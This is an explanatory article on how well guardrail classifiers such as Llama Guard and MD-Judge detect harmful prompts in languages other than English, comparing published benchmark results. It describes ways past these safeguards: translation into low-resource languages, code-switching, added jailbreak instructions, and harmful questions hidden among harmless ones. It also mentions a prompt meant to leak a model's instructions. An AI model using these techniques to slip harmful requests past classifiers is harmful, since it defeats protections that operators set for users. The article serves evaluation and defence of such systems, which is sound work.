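# How well guardrail classifiers detect harmful prompts outside English

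## What is a guardrail classifier, and how is it scored across languages?

A guardrail classifier, or guardrail, is a model that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI chatbot and labels it safe or unsafe. It is separate from the chat model, the large language model that writes the answers. If a user asks how to steal credit card numbers, the guardrail can catch the request before it reaches the chat model, or catch the answer before it reaches the user. The chatbot's operator decides what to do with the flagged message, and usually blocks it. People use chatbots in many languages, but developers built the first guardrails almost entirely from English examples, so it is worth measuring how much harmful text guardrails miss in other languages and how many harmless messages they block by mistake.

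### How Llama Guard works

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern that many later guardrails follow. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a fairly small general-purpose language model, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They used 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers that Meta's own specialists had labelled by hand, and held back a quarter for testing.

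Every input to Llama Guard contains a policy (a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a plain description of each), the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. In one example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under the criminal planning category.

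Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can replace it without retraining the model. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to use only the categories in the policy it was given. "Harmful" therefore means harmful under a particular policy.

The third version, Llama Guard 3, uses a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a policy with 14 categories. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, it supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta added human-written and synthetic conversations in the new languages to the training data, including harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse, to reduce false alarms. Other companies' guardrails keep the same basic design. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces a Polish guardrail,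 lists several of them, including Qwen3Guard, which adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.

### Guardrails and refusals

Chat models can also refuse harmful requests on their own, because developers train them on examples that include refusals. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) name this training and a separate guardrail on the model's inputs and outputs as the two main strategies.

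Papers use "guardrails" and "safeguards" for both classifiers and chat models' own safety behavior. For example, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how government AI institutes from several countries tested whether "safeguards" work in ten languages. They tested the answers of two chat models, so the results don't directly measure how well a classifier like Llama Guard performs.

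An operator can change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two releases of one model with identical weights. Fable, the public release, has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic accepts that Fable's classifiers will block some benign requests as a result.

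*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a rough idea of what the second layer adds. Meta's team put Llama Guard 3 on both the input and the output of its largest Llama 3 chat model. In English, policy violations fell by 86% and wrongful refusals rose by 102%. In Italian, a supported language, violations fell by only 48% and wrongful refusals rose by 29%. These changes are relative to the chat model's rates without the guardrail in each language, so they can't be used to rank the languages by overall safety. They suggest that the guardrail intervened less in Italian.

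### Why a guardrail might or might not work in another language

A guardrail's base model has already processed text in many languages before anyone fine-tunes it for safety. About 8% of Llama 3's training text was multilingual, and Meta's pipeline sorted web documents into 176 languages. If the base model represents a Thai request much as it represents the same request in English, what it learns from English safety examples may carry over to Thai. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and some guardrails are designed to depend on it. *CREST* (2025), for example, trains on 13 languages to cover 100.

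A guardrail classifier may work poorly in a language if its training included few safety examples in that language. Inan and colleagues used only English safety examples, on a base model whose own training text was mostly English, and they explicitly declined to guarantee adequate performance in other languages. A model can translate a language well and still have been trained on few examples of threats or slurs in it.

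Joshi and colleagues compared two guardrails built on the same base model, one trained only on English and the other also trained on translations into eight other languages. Across several test sets in nine languages, including English, the English-only guardrail averaged 64 out of 100 on F1, an accuracy score, and the multilingual one averaged 82. So some of the skill learned from English examples transfers to other languages, but adding translated examples improves detection considerably.

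### The 2023 findings on chat models

Concern about languages began with chat models. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, and gave them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT produced unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and an average of 10.19% of the translated ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 0.95% and 5.96%. They attributed the difference to the mismatch described above, in which chat models learn many languages in their initial training but receive their later safety training mostly in English. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested four chat models with XSafety, their own ten-language set, and also found more unsafe answers outside English in all four.

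Translation had become an easy jailbreak, a way of getting a harmful answer past a model's safeguards. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites a 79% success rate against GPT-4 for prompts in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested four guardrails to see whether a separate guardrail would catch what the chat model let through.

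Chat models have improved since 2023, but unevenly. Vij and colleagues found that both of their models stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. An online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, reports minimal differences across seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. But *LSR* (2026) found that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

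### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

"Resource" here means text available for training models. Deng and colleagues measured it by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages, such as Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. Medium-resource languages, such as Arabic, Korean and Thai, each make up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each make up less than 0.1%. In a small pilot with 15 prompts and 30 languages, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers about 11% of the time in high-resource languages and 55% of the time in low-resource ones.

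A language's resource level doesn't depend on how many people speak it. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers but still counts as low-resource, and ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28% of the 315 prompts in Bengali. Resource level also doesn't determine whether a guardrail officially supports a language. Llama Guard 3's list of supported languages includes Thai, which is medium-resource, but not Chinese or Russian, which are high-resource.

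### Recall, precision, false positive rate and F1

A hypothetical test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, in English and in translation. In English, a guardrail flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

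Most papers on guardrails report a single number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A guardrail that flags only one blatantly harmful prompt has perfect precision but a very low F1. Some papers report F1 as a fraction and others multiply it by 100. The English guardrail scores 84 on the second scale.

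Now suppose that two guardrails, A and B, take the same test in another language.

| Guardrail | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 | F1 without the harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 89% | 84 | 89 |
| A, other language | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 91% | 65 | 67 |
| B, other language | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 61% | 75 | 97 |

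Both have lower F1 scores than the English guardrail, and B beats A by ten points. But A misses half of the harmful prompts, while B catches nearly all of them and also blocks most prompts from ordinary users. F1 alone can't tell an operator which of these problems a guardrail has. A guardrail that flags every prompt would score 67 on this test, slightly better than A.

Llama Guard 3 looks like a mild case of A in Meta's own figures. When it judged chatbot answers in Meta's internal test set, its F1 fell from 94 in English to 86 on the multilingual part, almost entirely because it missed more harmful answers. Recall fell from 93% to about 81%, while the false positive rate fell only slightly, from 4.0% to 3.3%.

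A single model can also produce both kinds of failure. Llama Guard's score for a text is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its output, and an operator can choose how high that probability must be for the text to be flagged. Lowering this cut-off raises both recall and false positives. A cut-off that suits English could therefore be too strict or too lax in Korean, even if the model ranks Korean prompts sensibly by harmfulness.

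F1 also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the test. If the English guardrail above faced 900 harmless prompts instead of 100, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would wrongly flag 90 of them and its F1 would drop from 84 to 59. This problem affects comparisons of F1 scores from different datasets, but not comparisons of languages within one translated dataset, where the ratio stays the same.

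### What the labels leave out

All of these measures treat the test set's labels as correct, but those labels may follow a different policy from the guardrail's. Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cut-off and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard reached 0.945 on prompts from their own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations with its own definition of toxicity. Both sets are in English, so a large drop in score between test sets may have nothing to do with language.

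Translation can also make scores inaccurate, because researchers often translate an English prompt by machine and keep its original label even if the meaning has changed. In an example from *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), a prompt about ways to take advantage of marginalized groups in business became, in Latvian, a harmless question about using the advantages of marginalized groups. A guardrail that labels the Latvian version safe is right, but it is scored as having missed a harmful prompt. A native speaker found 2 such mistranslations among the 19 prompts that the chat model GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian. Those 19 came from a set of 256 and were the most likely to be mistranslated, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower.

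Better translation helps only up to a point. In *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025), people rewrote toxic prompts to suit each of 28 languages and labelled the results. The ten language models it tested usually had acceptable accuracy, but they agreed poorly with the human judges on how toxic a prompt was overall and did worst on subtle material such as microaggressions.

### Tests with no harmless prompts

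Some multilingual test sets, including XSafety and the 315 prompts of Deng and colleagues, contain only harmful items. A guardrail can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is always 1 and the formula shrinks to

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

In the last column of the table, B now scores 97, against 89 for the English guardrail, so it appears to work better outside English than in English. B still tends to block harmless prompts, but this test can't detect that. A rise in F1 outside English on a set like this may just mean that the guardrail flags more prompts of every kind.

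F1 on a harmful-only set is really recall in another form, and solving for R recovers it:

R = F1 / (2 − F1)

F1 has to be a fraction here, so a score of 89 is entered as 0.89, which gives a recall of about 80%. The conversion is exact for a single language, but applying it to an average F1 over several languages somewhat underestimates average recall, because the relation between the two measures is curved. If a guardrail catches 20% of harmful prompts in one language and 90% in another, its average recall is 55%, but converting its average F1 of 64 gives 47%.

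## How much worse do guardrails detect harmful text outside English?

How much detection worsens outside English depends mostly on the guardrail. In October 2024, Yang and colleagues tested four guardrails on seven sets of prompts in English and other languages, and published average F1 scores for five of the sets in one table. On every set in that table, one guardrail scored 3 to 5 points lower outside English than in English, while another scored 10 to 49 points lower.

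### The 2024 study

Three of the seven sets existed only in English: ToxicChat, Nvidia's Aegis and OpenAI's Moderation. Yang and colleagues translated them with Google Translate into three high-resource languages (Chinese, German and Russian), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Indonesian) and two low-resource languages (Bengali and Swahili). The translated sets contain 1,000 to 1,680 prompts per language.

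The other four sets were already multilingual. Two of them, RTP-LX and XSafety, are in the table below. MultiJail, the set of 315 prompts from the 2023 jailbreak study, belongs with the other jailbreak tests. The last, PTP, has different prompts in each language, so a gap between two languages could come from differences in the prompts.

All four guardrails are small models that anyone can download. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 come from Meta. Aegis-Defensive is the original Llama Guard further trained on Aegis data, which gives it an advantage on the Aegis set. MD-Judge is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model. Yang and colleagues describe only Llama Guard 3 as multilingual, and Meta officially supports it in only one of their eight translation languages, German.

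In each cell, the first number is the F1 score in English and the second is the average for the other languages.

| Guardrail | Moderation | Aegis | ToxicChat | RTP-LX | XSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 78 / 74 | 69 / 64 | 46 / 42 | 49 / 45 | 43 / 39 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76 / 74 | 60 / 56 | 42 / 34 | 40 / 36 | 36 / 33 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 67 / 56 | 85 / 79 | 64 / 44 | 87 / 87 | 68 / 73 |
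| MD-Judge | 77 / 67 | 85 / 35 | 81 / 47 | 92 / 43 | 59 / 29 |

MD-Judge does much worse outside English. Its average score over the five sets is 79 in English, the highest of the four guardrails, and 44 in other languages, the lowest. An operator who chose a guardrail by its English scores would have picked the one that performs worst in other languages.

Llama Guard 3's average falls only from 57 in English to 53 in other languages, but it also detects harmful text poorly in English. It scores between 43 and 49 in English on three of the five sets, so language isn't its main problem on those sets. MD-Judge loses 34 points on ToxicChat but still has the highest score of the four guardrails outside English.

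Differing definitions of harm explain part of those low English scores. RTP-LX tests for toxicity. *MrGuard*, a follow-up study by Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), counted an RTP-LX prompt as unsafe if its average toxicity rating was above 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, which includes a lot of mildly rude text. Llama Guard 3's default policy is a list of hazards, and many rude messages don't fall under any of them.

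### Does a better-matched policy help?

Yang and colleagues tested guardrails on Moderation and RTP-LX after replacing each guardrail's default policy with one written for the dataset. Fourteen of the 16 scores rose. Llama Guard 2 gained the most on RTP-LX, rising from 40 to 53 in English and from 36 to 52 in the other languages, so the gap between them nearly disappeared.

The new policy helped Llama Guard 3 much more in English than in other languages. Its RTP-LX score rose from 49 to 60 in English but only from 45 to 50 in the others, widening the gap from 4 points to 10. However, the published non-English score under the new policy, 50.19, is identical to MD-Judge's in the same column, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

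The customized policy did the clearest harm to MD-Judge on Moderation, where it raised the English score from 77 to 81 but lowered the non-English score from 67 to 64. The only other drop was about one point, for Aegis-Defensive on English RTP-LX prompts. Yang and colleagues concluded that detecting unsafe content in many languages requires a customized policy. Their results support using one to improve scores in general, but not to make scores more equal across languages, because the gap between English and non-English scores grew in four of the eight pairs of guardrail and dataset.

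How strictly a guardrail treats borderline cases can matter even more. An operator can count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as either unsafe or safe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8B version scores 92 on RTP-LX in English and averages 84 over a group of 30 less common languages when controversial prompts count as unsafe. When they count as safe, the scores drop to 75 and 44, and the gap grows from 8 points to 31.

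### Differences between languages

An average over many languages can hide a collapse in a few of them. Yang and colleagues broke down Aegis-Defensive's F1 scores by resource level:

| Dataset | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85 | 83 | 78 | 67 |
| Moderation | 69 | 64 | 61 | 52 |
| ToxicChat | 64 | 54 | 45 | 23 |

(The Moderation row seems to use the customized policy, since its English score matches that test.)

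On the Aegis set, scores for German and Chinese are nearly as high as for English, but the score for Bengali and Swahili is 18 points lower. On ToxicChat, scores fall from English to high-resource languages and again to low-resource languages, where the score is barely a third of the English one. The non-English average of 44 on ToxicChat is therefore a poor estimate for either high-resource or low-resource languages.

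Aegis-Defensive produces many false alarms in low-resource languages, and these lower its F1 sharply because most ToxicChat messages are harmless. Its score of 23 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it misses most toxic Swahili messages.

Llama Guard 3's scores vary less between languages, and official support makes little difference. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports the model's RTP-LX scores for nine languages besides English. They range from 46 in Italian, which Meta officially supports, to 51 in Indonesian, which is unsupported. The model scores 50 in English and 47 in each of Arabic, Korean and Chinese, which are also unsupported.

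The gap is wider on the test set that Kumar, Jain and colleagues built for *PolyGuard* (2025), which consists mostly of translations that GPT-4o produced and then revised. According to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 scores 77 on this set in English, 71 in Spanish and French, which it supports, and 64 in Arabic and Japanese, which it doesn't. These losses of 6 to 13 points, compared with 3 to 5 in the 2024 study, show that Llama Guard 3's loss outside English varies between tests.

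Like MD-Judge, WildGuard does well in English but much worse in some other languages. Both are built on Mistral 7B and trained on English data. In *OpenGuardrails*, WildGuard scores 94 on RTP-LX prompts in English, 80 in Chinese and Spanish, 53 in Korean and 17 in Arabic. Arabic and Korean are both medium-resource languages, so resource level alone is a poor guide to how a particular guardrail will do.

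### Why Aegis-Defensive seems to improve on XSafety

In the 2024 table, Aegis-Defensive scores higher on XSafety in the other languages (73) than in English (68), the opposite of the usual pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may be the reason. They found that this guardrail had a high false positive rate in low-resource languages on the Aegis set, which includes harmless prompts. They counted every XSafety prompt as harmful, so extra flags can only raise the score on that set.

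Converted to recall, the two scores mean that Aegis-Defensive flagged about 51% of the prompts in English and 58% in other languages. On Moderation and ToxicChat, where false alarms lower the score, it lost 10 and 20 points. This fits the explanation but doesn't fully confirm it, because Bengali is the only one of the Aegis test's two low-resource languages that XSafety includes, and it is just one of XSafety's nine non-English languages. Either the flagging rate in Bengali was extreme or Aegis-Defensive also flags more in some larger languages.

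In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own guardrail, DuoGuard, with several others on six datasets. DuoGuard also did worse in German, a high-resource language, than in English on five of the datasets, with an F1 4 to 9 points lower. On the sixth, XSafety, its F1 was 12 points higher in German.

### Which results held up

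Kumar and colleagues ran the same four guardrails on several of the same datasets in 2025. The table compares their F1 scores with those of Yang and colleagues, again with English first and the other languages second.

| Guardrail | RTP-LX, 2024 | RTP-LX, 2025 | Moderation, 2024 | Moderation, 2025 | Aegis, 2024 | Aegis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 / 45 | 49 / 45 | 78 / 74 | 79 / 74 | 69 / 64 | 67 / 62 |
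| Llama Guard 2 | 40 / 36 | 39 / 35 | 76 / 74 | 76 / 73 | 60 / 56 | 61 / 52 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 87 / 87 | 84 / 83 | 67 / 56 | 71 / 59 | 85 / 79 | 84 / 75 |
| MD-Judge | 92 / 43 | 85 / 39 | 77 / 67 | 80 / 61 | 85 / 35 | 83 / 43 |

The results of the two tests match closely, especially for Llama Guard 3. MD-Judge's gap is larger in the second test on Moderation (18 points versus 10) and smaller on Aegis (40 versus 49), but it's still by far the largest overall. Kumar and colleagues used the 2024 study's translations for Aegis, so on that set they checked the scoring but not the translations.

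In their DuoGuard comparison, Deng and colleagues got similar results for Llama Guard 3 in German. It scored 49 in English and 50 in German on RTP-LX, 79 in both on Moderation, and 54 in English and 48 in German on ToxicChat. German is the easiest case because it is a supported, high-resource language closely related to English.

### The collapse on relabelled XSafety

XSafety is the exception. In the 2025 test, Llama Guard 3 scored 61 on XSafety's English prompts and 26 on its prompts in other languages. Taken at face value, that is a much larger drop than any the 2024 study found for this guardrail.

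Kumar and colleagues had good reason to change XSafety's labels. Wang and colleagues designed XSafety to test whether chat models give safe answers, with 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues, and many of the prompts are harmless in themselves. One says "I feel like my life has no meaning", and another asks the chat model to output its last 50 words, to see if it will leak its instructions. A guardrail that labels these prompts safe is arguably right, but the 2024 study lowered its score for doing so.

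Later papers fixed this in different ways. In *MrGuard*, Yang and colleagues kept only six of the 14 issues, such as crimes and insults, and still counted every remaining prompt as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which prompts were harmful. Llama Guard 3's F1 scores under each approach are:

| Test | Prompts counted as harmful | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | All | 43 | 39 |
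| Yang and colleagues, *MrGuard* | All, from six issues | 64 | 61 (French, Hindi and Japanese) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Those GPT-4o judged harmful | 61 | 26 |

Only the last approach produces a large gap. Ten of the eleven systems that Kumar and colleagues tested this way scored at least 21 points lower outside English, and MD-Judge fell from 69 to 17. The other system, Google's commercial moderation service, scored 9 points lower.

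Kumar and colleagues explain in an appendix that GPT-4o labelled the prompts twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of Aegis. Llama Guard 3's score drops by 35 points with the first set of labels and 31 with the second, so the choice of instructions isn't the cause. They don't say whether GPT-4o labelled each translation separately or whether its labels for the English prompts were reused for the translations.

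There are still several reasons to think the labels are at fault. The PolyGuard models had training data in eight of XSafety's nine non-English languages. The best of them loses 8 points on RTP-LX and 5 on Moderation, but 37 on XSafety. Kumar and colleagues suggest that XSafety's short prompts put their models at a disadvantage against Google's service, but the English prompts are also short, and PolyGuard easily outperforms Google's service on those.

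A rough calculation points the same way. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all harmful prompts)

In the 2024 study, where every prompt counted as harmful, Llama Guard 3's scores correspond to flagging about 27% of XSafety prompts in English and 25% in other languages. It probably flagged similar shares in 2025, since its other scores barely changed. If GPT-4o labelled 30% of the prompts harmful in every language, an F1 of 61 in English means that about 64% of the flagged prompts were harmful. An F1 of 26 in other languages means that only 29% were, which is no better than flagging prompts at random. Llama Guard 3 is unlikely to be that bad outside English, since it scored 74 on Moderation there.

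This pattern would appear if the labels were mismatched, or if GPT-4o labelled a much smaller share of the translations harmful. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) also reports a very different result on XSafety, with PolyGuard reaching 96% accuracy over all ten languages. Accuracy isn't F1, but that figure is hard to reconcile with a guardrail that fails in nine of the ten. The drop from 61 to 26 is better treated as a problem with this version of the test than as a measure of Llama Guard 3's language gap.

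### Limits of the 2024 study

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited because it tested only open-source guardrails, covered few languages, and relied entirely on Google Translate for translations.

Kumar and colleagues partly filled the first gap by testing three commercial services. On RTP-LX, Google's service scored 90 in English and 83 in other languages, OpenAI's scored 88 and 74, and Perspective API, a toxicity detector, scored 97 and 82. On Moderation, all three scored 5 to 6 points lower outside English. The commercial services lost more accuracy than Llama Guard 3 did on these two sets, but much less than MD-Judge.

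The narrow language coverage matters most for low-resource languages. The resource-level table covers only two of them, Bengali and Swahili, and only one guardrail. It can't show whether these two languages are typical, or whether Llama Guard 3's performance would decline in the same way.

Translation errors are a concern too. Wang and colleagues also started with Google Translate for XSafety, and professional proofreaders then changed 15.5% of the translations in a first round and 3.4% in a second. But some of those changes adapted prompts to local culture, and a clumsy translation can still be recognizably harmful. Kumar and colleagues had people judge whether samples of original texts and their translations in 16 languages were harmful. The majority verdicts on the original and the translation nearly always agreed (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though individual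 judges agreed with each other much less (0.46). Those translations came from systems other than Google Translate, however, and the 16 languages didn't include Bengali or Swahili.

RTP-LX is a better check on the effect of bad translation, because people rewrote its prompts for each language. MD-Judge lost 49 points on it and Llama Guard 3 lost 4, similar to their losses on the machine-translated Aegis set. Bad translation therefore can't be the main reason the two guardrails differ, though it may still account for some of the steep losses in Bengali and Swahili.

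## Do multilingual jailbreak prompts get past guardrails?

Many multilingual jailbreak prompts get past guardrails, though how many depends on the guardrail and the kind of prompt. Llama Guard 3 missed only slightly more of the MultiJail prompts in other languages than in English, while MD-Judge missed most of them. But Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all harmful questions that researchers placed among harmless ones.

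### Translated and code-switched prompts

Despite its name, MultiJail consists of plain harmful questions whose only jailbreak trick is the language. Deng and colleagues took 300 of the 315 prompts from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers, keeping only the first sentence of each conversation. They took the other 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues tested their four guardrails on the English prompts, the nine translations, and code-switched versions, which mix several languages within a sentence. The code-switched prompts came from CSRT, an existing test set written with the help of GPT-4. The table shows F1 scores, with approximate recall in brackets.

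| Guardrail | English | Other single languages | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 (67%) | 77 (62%) | 75 (60%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75 (60%) | 63 (46%) | 63 (46%) |
| Aegis-Defensive | 94 (90%) | 84 (72%) | 86 (76%) |
| MD-Judge | 92 (86%) | 37 (23%) | 50 (33%) |

All eight scores in the English and code-switched columns match a whole number of flagged prompts out of 315 with no false alarms, which confirms that every prompt counted as harmful. For instance, Llama Guard 3's English score of 80.23 corresponds exactly to 211 correct flags. The recall figures for the middle column are slightly too low because that column averages nine languages.

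All four guardrails did worse on code-switched prompts than on English ones. Most of that drop also appears when the prompt is entirely in one non-English language, although Yang and colleagues conclude that code-switching causes a significant drop. Compared with single non-English languages, code-switching lowered only Llama Guard 3's score, by 1.5 points. Llama Guard 2 scored the same on both, and MD-Judge scored 13 points higher on code-switched prompts.

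This is probably because code-switched prompts still contain some English, which an English-trained guardrail can recognize. Chat models showed the opposite pattern. CSRT found that mixing languages drew more harmful answers from them than using one language at a time.

### Repeats of the code-switching test

Kumar and colleagues ran the same four guardrails on CSRT in 2025 and got similar results for three of them. MD-Judge's score fell from 91 in English to 50 on code-switched prompts, Llama Guard 2's from 78 to 66, and Aegis-Defensive's from 91 to 81. Llama Guard 3's score barely changed, from 79.7 to 79.8. GPT-4o decided which prompts were harmful, so these scores don't convert to recall. All four guardrails scored higher on the code-switched prompts than on MultiJail's single-language translations, so Llama Guard 3's small extra loss in 2024 didn't recur.

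Code-switching also affected the commercial services unevenly. Google's score fell by only 1 point, while OpenAI's fell from 83 to 74 and Perspective API's from 54 to 33.

Kumar and colleagues also used a code-switched version of the Aegis set from the 2024 study, in which each prompt mixes English with only one other language. The guardrail's loss is smaller here than on CSRT, as we would expect if English words help it.

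| Guardrail | English | Translated | English mixed with one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 67 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 61 | 52 | 59 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 84 | 75 | 80 |
| MD-Judge | 83 | 43 | 74 |

MD-Judge recovers most of what it lost in translation.

In *MrGuard*, Yang and colleagues mixed English with one other language in the MultiJail prompts, which they consider closer to how people code-switch. Llama Guard 3 dropped 3.6 points, from 80.7 to 77.1. Across the three tests, its loss from code-switching was between 0 and 5 points, and the largest loss amounts to 21 of 315 prompts.

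Other guardrails lost far more in the same test. Aegis-2.0, a newer guardrail trained on English data, fell from 87 to 46, and WildGuard fell from 95 to 82. Even so, all six guardrails scored at least as well on the code-switched prompts as they averaged on single-language prompts, which included English. WildGuard's single-language average was 63.

### Added jailbreak instructions

People who want a harmful answer often add text meant to stop the chat model from refusing. Deng and colleagues put one such instruction, written in English and copied from a public website, in front of every MultiJail prompt. In 2023 this raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers from about 10% or less to 72% for English prompts and 81% for prompts in other languages. GPT-4's rates rose to 28% and 41%.

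Yang and colleagues gave these combined prompts to the guardrails. They then replaced the English instruction with instructions in other languages, which a program had generated and refined against a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B. These are the F1 scores:

| Guardrail | English instruction, English question | English instruction, question in another language | Generated instruction and question, both in another language |
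|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83 | 71 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64 | 51 | 40 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 99 | 100 | 73 |
| MD-Judge | 100 | 100 | 13 |

Aegis-Defensive and MD-Judge flagged nearly every prompt with the English instruction, whatever the language of the question. MD-Judge had flagged only about 23% of the same non-English questions without the instruction, so it must have been reacting to the instruction. Since every prompt contained the same instruction, the near-perfect scores mostly show that these two guardrails recognize one well-known piece of English text. The test didn't include harmless questions with the instruction attached, so it can't show whether the question affected the guardrails' decisions.

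The same instruction had the opposite effect on both Llama Guards when the question wasn't in English. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from about 62% to 56%, and Llama Guard 2's from 46% to 34%.

With the generated instructions, MD-Judge's score of 13 means that it flagged only about 7% of the prompts. The change of language may not explain this, because the instructions also differ in how they were written. One is a widely shared text that a person wrote, and the others came from a program that searched for wording that works. Yang and colleagues report no scores for generated instructions in English. If MD-Judge also missed those, the language of the instruction would matter much less than it appears to in the table.

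A fairer comparison is with the plain non-English questions, because only the instruction differs. Compared with those questions, the generated instructions lowered recall by about 11 points for Llama Guard 3, 15 for Aegis-Defensive, 16 for MD-Judge and 21 for Llama Guard 2. So the instructions help harmful questions get past all four guardrails, but by much less than MD-Judge's fall from 100 to 13 suggests.

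### Harmful questions among harmless ones

The largest losses come from prompts that surround a harmful question with unrelated harmless ones in another language. In *MrGuard*, Yang and colleagues tested six guardrails on such prompts, using MultiJail questions and again counting every prompt as harmful. The F1 scores are averaged over several languages in which the harmful question was written.

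| Guardrail | Harmful question alone | Among harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 97 | 92 |
| GuardReasoner | 85 | 79 |
| WildGuard | 63 | 46 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 | 9 |
| Aegis-2.0 | 36 | 2 |
| DuoGuard | 52 | 1 |

Llama Guard 3's recall fell from about 63% to 5%. Its F1 score on XSafety prompts also fell, from 62 to 6.

MrGuard and GuardReasoner, the two guardrails that held up best, both output their reasoning along with a label, and Yang and colleagues credit this reasoning for the guardrails' robustness. Comparing GuardReasoner with Llama Guard 3 supports this, because both build on Llama 3.1 8B. GuardReasoner's safety training was entirely in English, so multilingual examples can't explain its advantage. But WildGuard lost only 17 points without writing out its reasoning, so something else in a guardrail's training must matter too.

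Yang and colleagues say the surrounding questions are in a low-resource language, but all of them are in Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues class as high-resource. More importantly, they report no version in which the harmful and harmless questions are all in English. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the foreign language and how much from the distraction. Distraction probably accounts for more of the loss in Llama Guard 3, because translation and code-switching lowered its score by only a few points on the same questions, compared with 68 here.

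A second test also found Llama Guard 3 weak on such prompts, though less so. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, wrote 100 of them in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half with a harmful question in the middle and half without. Llama Guard 3 labelled 62% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts,

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

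so Llama Guard 3 flagged the harmful prompts 24 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. Its recall was therefore at least 24%, well above the 5% in the other test, although 100 prompts give only a rough estimate.

Upadhayay and Behzadan's guardrail, X-Guard, got 83% right. It detects this type of prompt, translates the parts into English one by one, and judges the result. This test had no single-language control either, so X-Guard's lead could come from the translation, from handling the questions separately, or both.

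### Does a missed prompt lead to a harmful answer?

A prompt that gets past the input guardrail succeeds only if the chat model gives a harmful answer and any guardrail on the output misses it. If a guardrail misses 40% of harmful prompts and the chat model answers 5% of all harmful prompts harmfully, then about 2% of harmful prompts would produce a harmful answer, before any check on the output. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the chat model may find the missed prompts easier or harder to refuse than the rest. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues tested the missed prompts on a chat model.

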